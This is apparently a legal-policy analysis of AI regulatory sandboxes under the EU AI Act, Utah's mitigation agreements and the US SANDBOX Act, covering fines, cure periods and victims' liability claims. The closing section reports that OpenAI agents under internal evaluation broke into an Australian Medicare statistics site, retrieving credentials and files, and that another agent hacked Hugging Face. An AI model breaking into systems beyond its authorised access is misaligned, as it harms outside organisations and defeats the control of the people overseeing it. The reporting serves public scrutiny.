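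The scope of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that market AI systems and companies that market general-purpose AI models. Sandboxes are for systems, while the Act's duties on systemic risk fall on the providers of models. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
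- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- keep the model and the hardware it runs on secure.

The Commission enforces these duties and, under Article 101, can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, a national sandbox cannot relieve a developer of a fine for neglecting systemic risk. The national authority running the sandbox also cannot give authoritative guidance on Article 55.

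These powers are new. The rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By October, the Commission faced its first enforcement test, over incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

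The Omnibus has made it harder to separate systems from models. Under the new Article 57(3a), the AI Office may set up its own sandbox for certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a leading laboratory's chatbot or AI agent. Small companies and small mid-caps get priority, but large companies can also apply. The AI Office replaces the national regulator within this sandbox, so following its guidance could protect a developer from fines.

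Suppose a developer follows all the guidance while testing a new agent in the AI Office's sandbox, but the agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The developer might face two fines, one for breaches concerning the agent as a system and another under Article 101 for failing to assess the underlying model's risks as Article 55 requires. Article 57(12) would rule out the first. The developer's lawyers would argue that it also rules out the second, because it covers "infringements of this Regulation" and Article 55 is part of the regulation. They would add that the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which should not punish conduct its own staff had guided.

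Joining the sandbox probably does not protect a company from a fine under Article 101. Article 57(3a) admits only AI systems to the sandbox, and the Omnibus gave the AI Office separate powers to impose fines concerning systems, in Article 75c, without changing the Commission's power over models. But the text does not settle the point expressly, and the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company that had followed the AI Office's advice. If the AI Office opens its sandbox, it could avoid the dispute by stating in each plan that the plan does not cover the duties on models.

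The sandbox's relief from fines probably doesn't cover periodic penalty payments, which the Act treats separately from administrative fines. Article 75c allows the AI Office to impose these payments, up to 5% of average daily turnover, for each day that a company defies an order, for example by refusing an inspection. Even if the relief did cover them, a company that defied an order would have trouble showing good faith.

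The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) discusses recent warnings of AI catastrophe alongside the Act's provisions for experimentation, and suggests that the law's willingness to keep experimenting makes it less stable. For AI models, the sandboxes give little cause for that worry because they don't change the duties on systemic risk.

The fine waiver is more worrying for systems that could do very large harm without posing a "systemic risk" in the Act's sense. Software that helps to control an electricity grid is a high-risk system, and the Omnibus leaves its supervision to national authorities. If a company tested such software in a national sandbox, followed the plan in good faith and caused a blackout in which people died, the waiver would apply in full. The reversibility condition should stop the most dangerous tests of this kind from starting, which is a good reason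 for regulators to read it strictly.

### The first year of the code of practice

The EU has given developers some enforcement relief over systemic risk, but outside the sandboxes. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The Commission promised that if a signatory did not carry out all its commitments immediately, the AI Office would spend the first year treating it as acting in good faith and helping it comply, rather than accusing it of breaking the Act.

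The Commission gave up little by making this promise, because its power to fine model providers did not begin until 2 August 2026, the day the leniency ended. The promise mainly assured signatories that the Commission would not later punish them for a slow start. The leniency covered late or incomplete paperwork and procedures, and did not limit claims by anyone injured by a model.

Signing the code still helps a little, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under it into account when setting a fine. However, according to the recitals to the Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and grant no presumption of conformity. A signatory that causes a disaster can therefore cite its signature to seek a smaller fine, but it can still be fined.

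### What "remain liable" is worth

Article 57(12) leaves victims with the rights they already have under liability law, which a new Product Liability Directive is about to change. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless, so this is a form of strict liability. Only natural persons can claim, and only for some kinds of damage.

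| Harm done by an AI trial | Covered by the new directive? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a home or other private property | Yes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data is used for professional purposes |
| Damage to property used only for work | No |
| Financial loss, discrimination or breach of privacy, on its own | No |

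If a model in a trial helped someone spread a disease, the resulting deaths would be a kind of damage the directive covers. The families would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the deaths, but the involvement of a criminal would not by itself reduce the developer's liability. If an AI agent shut down the computers of a thousand businesses and caused a billion euros in losses, the directive would not compensate them. The businesses would have to sue under national law, and the rules on purely financial loss vary considerably between countries.

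A manufacturer has a defence under the directive if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Sandboxes are designed for products that are not yet on the market, but a company testing in one may not have this defence, because the directive defines both terms broadly, to include supplying a product for use free of charge in the course of business. A company that gives its software to 500 patients in a trial has arguably done that, even if the AI Act calls the trial a test. The AI Act's rule that a proper test does not count as reaching the market applies only for the purposes of that Act.

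An older case supports the same conclusion. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital had ruined a donated kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid made at another hospital run by the same county. The county argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, which was the equivalent test under the 1985 directive. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the defence because the hospital had used the fluid to prepare the kidney for a patient's transplant.

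A laboratory that lets only its own staff use an unreleased model has a better chance with the defence because it has not supplied the model to anyone. A claimant could still argue that using the model in the course of business puts it into service. Until a court decides, an outsider harmed by such internal use cannot count on compensation under the directive.

The company may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This defence is a particular concern in sandboxes, since companies enter them partly to find dangers that nobody yet understands. But it is hard to establish, because courts ask what the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed, not what the company knew. Following a regulator's guidance is not by itself a defence, because the directive excuses defects that result from complying with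 legal requirements, not advice.

Where the new Product Liability Directive does not apply, victims must rely on national law and often have to prove fault. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped them by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, the court could also, in certain conditions, have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most to people whose claims fall outside the Product Liability Directive, such as a job applicant whom a tested system unlawfully rejected.

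The surviving directive gives claimants similar help with the claims it does cover. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. It can presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. These powers could be important after a sandbox trial. Under the draft sandbox rules, the regulator's exit report must record any serious incidents, but the regulator may publish the report only if the company agrees. Without a court order, a victim might never see that report, which could be the most useful document in her case.

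The directive also bars member states from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. The 1985 version let them cap a producer's total liability at €70 million or more for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. A government could no longer attract AI companies to its sandbox by capping damages for claims under the directive.

But the directive cannot make an insolvent company pay. The draft sandbox rules require no insurance, deposit or proof of funds from participants. A company from outside the EU must appoint a representative who can be held liable, but the draft does not require the representative to have any money either. If a start-up with €5 million in assets injures a thousand people, they will receive no more than €5,000 each on average, even if they all win in court.

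## Utah: cure periods, reduced fines and delayed restitution

Utah lets officials negotiate relief with each company in a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement, so an injured person's legal position depends heavily on that contract. The EU's AI Act instead fixes the relief in advance for every sandbox.

### How a company gets an agreement

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to grant temporary relief from state rules. A company applies to the office and must show that:

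- it can develop and test the technology responsibly;
- it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test;
- the possible benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement;
- it has an effective plan to monitor and reduce the risks it has identified;
- the scale, scope and duration of the test suit the risk.

The office can grant relief only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs. For the health pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

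Utah's test of financial resources goes further than the EU's draft sandbox rules, which require no proof of funds. But the test is vague, because "obligations during testing" might mean damages or only the cost of running the trial and filing reports. The act also sets no amount and does not mention insurance.

Under the 2024 text, each agreement had to specify the number and types of users, any geographic limits, the safeguards and the regulatory relief. An agreement could last 12 months, with one 12-month extension. The office could remove a company at any time and for any reason, so it did not have to prove a breach before stopping a trial that looked dangerous.

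The company remained subject to every law that the agreement did not expressly waive or modify. The act also disclaimed the state's responsibility for losses arising from a company's participation. Someone hurt in a test of the company's AI could therefore sue the company but would struggle to recover anything from the state.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The 2024 act defined mitigation as terms covering "when restitution to users may be required", any cure period before penalties, reduced civil fines, and anything else tailored to the technology. The word "when" is ambiguous and might have let an agreement either postpone restitution to users or set the cases in which the company owed it. Either way, the phrase did not cover restitution to anyone else.

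The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), or H.B. 320, rewrote the definition. It passed the House 69–0 and the Senate 28–0, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker. The bill took effect on 6 May.

| Subject | 2024 act | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution to users | An agreement could set when the company owed it | The act no longer mentions it |
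| Limits on a trial | Had to cover users and territory | Still compulsory, but need not cover users or territory |
| Reporting harm | Companies had to report harm to consumers immediately | Each agreement sets its own deadline, if any |
| Audits | Extra cybersecurity audits for riskier products, if the office chose | The office must audit every participant regularly |
| Maximum length | Two years | Three years |
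| State's responsibility | None for losses from a company's participation | Also none for what a company does in accordance with its agreement |

Dropping restitution probably helps injured users, because it removes the clearest legal basis for delaying their money. But an agreement can still include other "tailored" terms, so the safeguard is incomplete.

The new definition also describes an agreement as permitting a company to use its AI despite a law that might otherwise prevent it. The 2024 definition was less explicit. If a claimant argues that the company acted unlawfully, the company will now reply that a statute describes the conduct as permitted.

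The change to reporting is the most worrying. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended, no longer requires companies to report harm immediately, yet a regulator can stop a trial at any time only if it knows that something has gone wrong. Compulsory audits are an improvement, but an audit may come weeks after an injury. Several newer agreements fill the gap by setting their own 24-hour reporting deadline.

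The SANDBOX Act, a bill in the US Congress, would allow similar relief from federal rules for ten years, much longer than Utah's three.

In its two best-known agreements, Utah gave ElizaChat time to correct a breach and allowed Doctronic to do something the law reserves for licensed people. Neither agreement sets a reduced fine.

### ElizaChat's 30 days

Utah signed its first agreement in November 2024 with ElizaChat, a local company whose app talks with teenage students about their relationships, emotions and goals. Only licensed people may practise mental health therapy in Utah, and a conversation that starts with exam nerves can easily become therapy. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that the state gave the company 30 days to correct any such lapse.

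*Authorized AI Pilots*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public record of the state's agreements, describes how this worked. The agreement never allowed the app to provide therapy. If the app did so anyway, ElizaChat had to report the lapse, tell the affected users and fix the problem, and the licensing division would hold off on enforcement for 30 days. This did not protect ElizaChat from claims by students, parents or injured third parties, or from action by any other part of the state.

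Unlike a waiver, a cure period like this would still let a family cite the breach in court while the division waited to see whether the company would fix it.

Students under 18 needed written parental consent for regular use. The app assessed risk during the conversation and referred high-risk students to the company's clinical team, their emergency contacts and a licensed therapist. Human help therefore depended on the software detecting that a student was in trouble. ElizaChat had to report within 24 hours any incident that harmed a user's health, safety or finances. The state's summary lists no insurance requirement.

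The agreement expired in November 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page describes what the trial was meant to test, including how reliably the app referred serious cases to people. It gives no results and does not show whether the company ever needed its 30-day cure period.

The arrangement seems sensible for an app that occasionally sounds too much like a therapist. The company can find the conversations, put the students in touch with a professional and change the software. A company that expected an immediate penalty might prefer not to look for such conversations. But if a student hurt himself after a bad conversation, the cure would protect other students without undoing his injury.

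### Doctronic's permission to renew prescriptions

The parties to the Doctronic pilot signed the contract in October 2025 and, according to Deseret News (2026), the programme went live in December, though accounts often date it to January 2026.

A patient verifies her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against an outside database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a physician. The contract schedules human review in three phases:

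1. A physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. A physician checks every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. Physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month.

From the second phase on, a patient may have taken the wrong drug before anyone reviews the decision. The state has since made that phase harder to reach by requiring 250 supervised renewals for each group of medicines, so success with allergy pills no longer counts as evidence about blood thinners. It also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

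Under the contract, Doctronic "may" authorise renewals, and the licensing division will "forgo any enforcement action" for unlicensed conduct. Doctronic would stress the first phrase, while an injured patient would stress the second, because a promise not to enforce a law leaves the law in place. No court has had to choose between these readings.

The division also agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided that the physician does not deal directly with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents the named physician as a safeguard and describes the licensing standards as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the contract. The patient can still sue the physician for malpractice, but the protection from discipline gives the physician one less reason to check the software's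 work.

According to the same answers, every participant must carry malpractice insurance covering AI, or insure itself, before enrolling a patient. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* page confirms that the programme has malpractice insurance. But the signed contract requires only "financial resources". Self-insurance means that the company pays claims from its own funds, so it does not protect patients if the company fails. The later agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, is better on this point because it requires malpractice insurance covering AI-related liability.

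Doctronic's monthly reports must state how many renewals the software accepted and refused, and how often the reviewing physicians agreed. The signed contract sets no deadline for reporting a bad health outcome, which mattered less when the act itself required immediate reports. The contract changes the office has described do not add a deadline.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports. Doctronic rated the cases in which its software and the clinicians disagreed as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. The office had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about convenience, round-the-clock access and help in several languages. In October 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a clinician checks every request, so the lack of serious incidents is little evidence of how the software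 would perform alone.

Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* describes a letter of 20 April in which the Utah Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the refill pilot. The board argued that every refill calls for clinical judgement, and that without it patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a controlled test and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer only for the first phase. The board has since set up a working group that comments on new proposals. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that some of these proposals could eventually dispense with human review.

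### A cure period when the victims are outsiders

ElizaChat and Doctronic mainly put their own users at risk. But Utah's sandbox is open to any AI product that conflicts with a state rule, including products whose mistakes harm people other than their users.

Suppose the state let a company test software that does the work of a licensed structural engineer, with at most 50 users and a 30-day cure period. One user, a landlord, relies on it when removing a wall. The building collapses and kills 60 tenants, none of whom had heard of the trial. A customer cap like those used in finance would not have prevented the deaths, because one customer's use of the software led to all of them.

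The company could use the next 30 days to withdraw the software, recheck every other plan it had approved and warn the people living in those buildings. The prospect of avoiding a penalty might also make it report the fault sooner. But these steps would only prevent further deaths. If the state then waived the penalty, it would reward the company for responding well to the collapse, however careless the company had been beforehand.

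The result would be worse if the company could keep the software running while it tried to cure the violation. ElizaChat's terms did not go that far. They delayed enforcement by one division, and the office could still end the agreement on any day. In the newer pilots that let AI recommend treatment, a severe incident triggers an immediate return to full human review. That helps when harm builds up over many decisions, but not when a single decision causes a disaster such as a building collapse.

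Utah has already included a 30-day cure period in broader contracts. In September 2026 it signed master agreements with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health that let each propose a series of pilots. If a problem arises in an approved pilot, the hospital system gets at least 30 days to fix it before enforcement, unless there is gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Because the exception depends on how badly the organisation behaved, ordinary carelessness qualifies for the cure period however many people it harms.

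The master agreements also treat a complete request to move a pilot to its next phase as approved if the office does not answer within 30 business days. A busy office could therefore reduce human review by failing to reply. As of October, the state had not approved any pilot under either agreement.

The tenants' families could still sue the engineering company, assuming its agreement preserved their claims, as Doctronic's did. If the company could not pay them in full, the act would not require the state to pay the rest.

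### The office's reply

The office would say it would never approve the engineering trial on those terms. According to its published answers, it is less willing to allow a test the greater the possible harm and the harder that harm is to undo. It negotiates each agreement separately, for one company, one product and a defined set of tasks. Outside clinicians review the medical proposals, and the office audits participants and verifies their key figures. It also insists that the relief applies only to enforcement by state agencies and does not protect anyone from lawsuits.

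This is fairly convincing for the current pilots. Nolla Health's software, for example, can prescribe only creams and gels for mild to moderate acne, and two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. The pilots have also excluded emergency care and unstable patients. A bad outcome would be serious for the patient but unlikely to spread.

Much of this caution is the office's own practice rather than a requirement of the act. Under the act, the office considers whether benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks and whether the company has suitably limited the trial. The act does not mention third parties or irreversible harm, and it allows a cure period for any breach. The office says that nothing is permanently excluded, so a less careful director could approve much riskier trials under the same law. The legislature could reduce that danger by limiting cure periods to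 breaches that have not yet seriously injured anyone.

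## The SANDBOX Act: up to ten years of waivers from US federal rules

Utah could waive its own prescribing rules for Doctronic, but not federal ones. The *SANDBOX Act* (S. 2750), a U.S. Senate bill, would let companies that use AI apply to have federal rules waived for up to ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it in September 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and is not a regulator, would run the programme.

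The bill would allow waivers of agency regulations and guidance, including regulations that Congress expressly told an agency to write. Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the programme could not waive federal statutes, rescind state laws or change consumers' rights to sue.

The limit on statutes matters more in some fields than in others. Kraus notes that the US Chamber of Commerce wants to relax the requirement that lenders explain credit refusals, because some AI models are hard to explain. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons, so waiving the regulation would leave the basic duty in place. Where Congress left the details to an agency, as it did with car safety standards, a waiver could remove most of the legal requirements.

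Companies can apply for waivers for AI products and for any "production method" that uses AI even in part. A chemical plant that wanted AI to run its safety checks could therefore ask for relief from a federal rule on preventing accidents.

### Ninety days to object

An applicant must name each rule it wants waived and explain why the benefits outweigh the reasonably foreseeable risks. The benefits can include jobs, innovation or the efficiency of the applicant's own business. The bill does not require information about insurance or, unlike Utah's act, about the applicant's finances.

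The application then goes through these steps:

1. OSTP sends it within 14 days to every agency whose rules are at stake.
2. Each agency has 90 days to approve or deny it, and may ask for 30 more.
3. If an agency would accept a safer version, the company gets 60 days to revise the application, and the agency gets up to 60 days to review it again.
4. If an agency refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP's director, who has 60 days to decide whether it has answered the agency's concerns.
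5. The waiver takes effect once the company has signed an agreement with the director and the agency.

If an agency misses its deadline, the director must presume that it does not object. There is a decent reason for this, since an agency could otherwise block an application by ignoring it, and a start-up may not survive a long wait. But an agency that refuses must explain in writing how the harm could occur, how likely it is, and why a partial waiver would not be enough, so the easiest course for an overworked agency is to let the deadline pass.

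If the agency stays silent, there is also no list of foreseeable risks, because that list is part of its written decision. The company's agreement must contain terms to reduce the listed risks, and the warning to consumers draws on the same list. The agency might still refuse to sign the agreement, but the bill does not settle whether it may.

The director can also apply for a waiver on OSTP's own initiative, and any company could then ask to use it. Kraus observes that if the agency refuses, OSTP can appeal and rule on its own appeal. The director's ruling on an appeal is not among the decisions that the bill lists as open to challenge in court, though a court might still review it under general administrative law.

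### How a waiver ends

A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it up to four times. The agency that wrote the rule has no vote on renewals. The director must grant each one unless the relevant facts have materially changed or the company is breaking its agreement and cannot fix the breach.

Companies must report certain incidents within 72 hours: harm to a consumer's health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices. The 72 hours run from the incident itself and not from its discovery, which is strict, and probably unworkable for harm that takes weeks to show. Yet a near miss does not count. Nor, on a plain reading, would a gas leak at the chemical plant that injured only people living nearby, because they are not its consumers. (The bill does not define "consumer", so a court could read the word more generously.)

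The director can do little in response to a report. Under the bill, the director can revoke a waiver only if the company has broken its agreement and has had 30 days to correct the breach. If the plant followed its agreement and the leak happened anyway, the director, unlike Utah's office, would have no stated power to end the waiver.

Agencies would have some ways around this. They could insist on a term that stops the trial after a serious injury. A company that ignored the term would still have 30 days before it could lose its waiver, but it would immediately lose its protection from penalties, because that protection depends on compliance with the agreement. Agencies would also keep powers that come from statutes, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's power to seek a court order against an imminent danger from air pollution.

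### Whose claims survive

Under section 702(k), while the company complies with its agreement, it is not subject to "criminal or civil enforcement" of the waived rule, and no agency may fine it or suspend its licence for breaking that rule. The law firm Steptoe, in *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion*, says the bill is in effect a government-wide programme of enforcement discretion.

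Under the same section, the programme may not waive or modify any "existing right of action of a consumer" to seek actual damages or an equitable remedy in court. Actual damages compensate for a proven loss, and an equitable remedy is usually a court order, such as an order to stop doing something.

This wording omits outsiders. It also omits punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct, and the fixed sums that some federal laws award without proof of loss, such as the $500 people can claim for an unlawful robocall.

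Most outsiders could probably still sue. The programme can waive only federal rules, so the plant's neighbours could still bring claims under state accident law, including for punitive damages if the state allows them. Another clause preserves every law that a waiver does not name. A company must also tell consumers that it is not immune from existing civil liability "for any loss or damage", which is broader than actual damages. The CHRO Association's *SANDBOX Act Proposed to Advance AI Innovation* notes that state AI laws would also remain in force. A waiver therefore could not cancel a fine under New York's RAISE Act.

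The gap affects claims that rest on the waived federal rule itself. Some federal statutes let private people sue over the breach of a regulation. A company could argue that such a lawsuit is "civil enforcement" of the rule, which section 702(k) stops. A consumer with a proven loss could cite the protected right of action in response, but an outsider or a consumer seeking the fixed $500 could not. There may be few such cases, but the gap is needless, and changing "a consumer" to "any person" and "actual damages" to "damages" would close most of it.

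As in Utah, even a claim that survives may be harder to win once the rule has been waived.

### The risks an agency must weigh

Agencies must weigh the benefits of a waiver against three kinds of risk:

- **Health and safety:** a risk likely to cause bodily harm, death or a substantial adverse effect on a person's health.
- **Economic damage:** a risk likely to cause "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets.
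- **Unfair or deceptive trade practices**, as federal consumer law defines them.

The health and safety definition covers any human being, so an agency can count the plant's neighbours. The definition of economic damage covers only consumers and only physical damage, so a trading program that lost a pension fund's money without deceiving anyone would cause no economic damage under it.

None of the definitions depends on how many people a failure could hurt, whether anyone could undo the harm, or whether it could spread from one company to others. The word "likely" can also exclude rare disasters. If the plant's AI had a one in 1,000 chance of releasing a gas cloud that killed 10,000 people, the expected toll would be ten deaths, but the system would not be likely to kill anyone. It would therefore meet the definition less easily than a machine that was likely to break a few wrists.

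An agency could still refuse the plant, because the bill tells agencies to consider whether benefits outweigh risks, and a sensible official would weigh a possible massacre heavily. But the company could argue on appeal that the danger falls outside the definition, and a White House office whose programme exists to encourage AI development would make the final decision.

Other bills in the same Congress address large-scale danger directly. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines risk to include several of the dangers listed in the state laws on frontier models. The *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create a sandbox only for finance and require applicants to explain why their projects would pose no systemic risk to the financial system and no risk to national security.

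The SANDBOX Act would currently change less for frontier model developers than its breadth suggests, because most US duties that expressly address catastrophic AI risk are in state laws, which OSTP could not waive. The Act poses a larger danger in industries such as chemicals, aviation and energy, where federal rules already guard against disasters and a company might want AI to do a job that those rules assign to a person.

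### The argument over the bill

In *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz's committee promised simpler regulation "while preserving accountability". Cruz has argued that the United States must not let China lead in AI, and has pointed to diagnostic tools that help stroke patients recover. Kraus accepts that slowing such tools has real drawbacks, but thinks it may be a mistake for the bill not to favour adapting old rules over scrapping them. Self-driving cars, for example, arguably need new standards rather than no standards.

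The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports a federal sandbox because health care, transport and finance have rules that can block useful AI. It cites California's programme for testing driverless cars and a 2020 World Bank study in which half of the agencies running sandboxes said they had revised regulations because of what they learned. The study is modest evidence because the regulators were assessing their own programmes. California's programme is better evidence, but it concerned one technology, whereas the SANDBOX Act covers nearly every federal agency.

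Cato also criticises the bill. It warns that a president could give favoured companies a decade of special treatment, that the power to waive rules has few limits, and that the bill gives OSTP and the agencies no money for the work. It suggests limiting the scope and length of waivers, and adding a veto over both approvals and denials.

Other critics reject the bill outright. The consumer group Public Citizen said it would give companies "hall passes" from safety rules and treat Americans as test subjects. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The Writers Guild of America West (2025), a screenwriters' union, objected that a decade is far longer than any pilot could need.

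Public Citizen goes too far in suggesting that companies could override laws they dislike, since statutes and state laws would still apply. The complaint about the waivers' length, which both a libertarian think tank and a trade union make, is much harder to answer. The bill refers to testing "on a limited basis" but caps neither customers nor sales, so millions of people could use a product for ten years, which would no longer be a test.

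The Trojan horse charge has some support in a less noticed part of the bill. Every year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress could act on it by simple majority, with no filibuster in the Senate. OSTP would have to explain why Congress should change or repeal each rule that companies had operated without, and each rule that an agency had *refused* to waive. This may be careless drafting, but as written, the bill would require the White House to argue for changing or repealing a safety rule if an agency refused to waive it.

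OSTP could also present a waiver period without a disaster as proof that the rule was unnecessary. But, as with the fintech trials, a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters, because an accident that happens once in fifty years probably wouldn't occur in a given decade anyway.

### Rival bills and where they stand

LegisLetter's *S. 2750* lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day Cruz introduced it. Two other proposals share much of the bill's design.

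Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced the *PIONEER Act* (S. 3998) in March 2026. It would extend waivers to companies in every industry, whether or not they use AI. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the other proposal, the financial sandbox (S. 2528), in July 2025.

| | SANDBOX Act | PIONEER Act | Financial sandbox (S. 2528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | White House science office, on appeal | White House regulatory office, on appeal | The financial regulators |
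| If the agency stays silent | No objection after 90 days, or 120 with an extension | No objection after 180 days, or 210 with an extension | Automatic approval after 240 days |
| Longest waiver | Ten years | Ten years | No maximum |
| Emergency stop | None | Immediate, for significant harm to the public | By court order |
| Systemic risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Applicant must explain why there is none |

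Lee's bill is safer in two respects. It allows the government to revoke a waiver at once if a company is causing significant harm to the health or safety of "the public", which would include the plant's neighbours. It also forbids an agency to waive a rule if that would prevent a harmed consumer from seeking actual damages or an equitable remedy. Cruz's bill would allow the waiver and preserve the consumer's claim, but the parties could then dispute what remains of the claim once the rule behind it no longer applies. Neither bill's wording protects the claims of outsiders such as the neighbours.

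The financial sandbox has come closest to passing. A House committee approved its version, H.R. 4801, in June 2026, and senators put another version into the CLARITY Act, a large cryptocurrency bill. Regulators would have to approve a project if it was "more likely than not" to meet the bill's standards, one of which is that it poses no systemic risk. If a regulator saw a 30% chance that a project would cause a market crash, it could refuse on the grounds that such a chance is itself a systemic risk, while the company could argue that it met the standard because there was a 70% chance of no crash.

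In *Sandbox or Quicksand*, a critique for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, Woodall (2026) argues that the systemic-risk test is weak because the legislation sets no standard for judging applicants' claims. He also objects that the House version lets regulators order a project to stop only when it is causing "unmitigable or irreparable harm", by which time the damage is done. Regulators could go to court earlier, when a project only poses a risk to markets, but Woodall doubts that they could easily use that power against a risk they had accepted when approving the project. New evidence might persuade a judge, but probably not before automated trading had caused harm.

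In July, 78 groups, including Americans for Financial Reform (2026), urged Senate leaders to reject the sandbox in the CLARITY Act. The Senate failed to advance the act on 15 September, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reported that the procedural vote was 49–50 and that the bill was still pending in late October.

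The White House has endorsed the general idea but not Cruz's terms. Its policy framework of 20 March asked Congress to create regulatory sandboxes, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework*. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) noted that the framework offered no details on how to turn its proposals into law. The draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to prepare risk plans, but eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* does not list a sandbox among the bill's main provisions.

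The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

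## AI agents that affected outsiders during tests and internal use in 2026

Utah's agreements and the SANDBOX Act deal mainly with harm to users and consumers. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic affected organisations that were neither users nor consumers. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as searching websites and filling in forms, with little human involvement.

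None of these incidents took place in a regulatory sandbox. Engineers also call a sealed-off computer environment a "sandbox", but no regulator is involved. The direct harm was small and far below the thresholds for catastrophe in state law. Most of the details come from the companies' investigations of their own models.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the model for internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's explanation. The model was experimental and not intended for release, and it lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's products. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on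 medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

When the agent had trouble finding the figure, it gained access to non-public parts of the site, ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

OpenAI named three other public bodies whose websites its models had accessed, though those cases were milder. One body's material appears to have been public already, and it is unclear whether another meant to keep its data private. OpenAI later reported a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

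Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct how OpenAI found and reported the breach. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find it, and did so only because another of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that hack, OpenAI searched its earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public.

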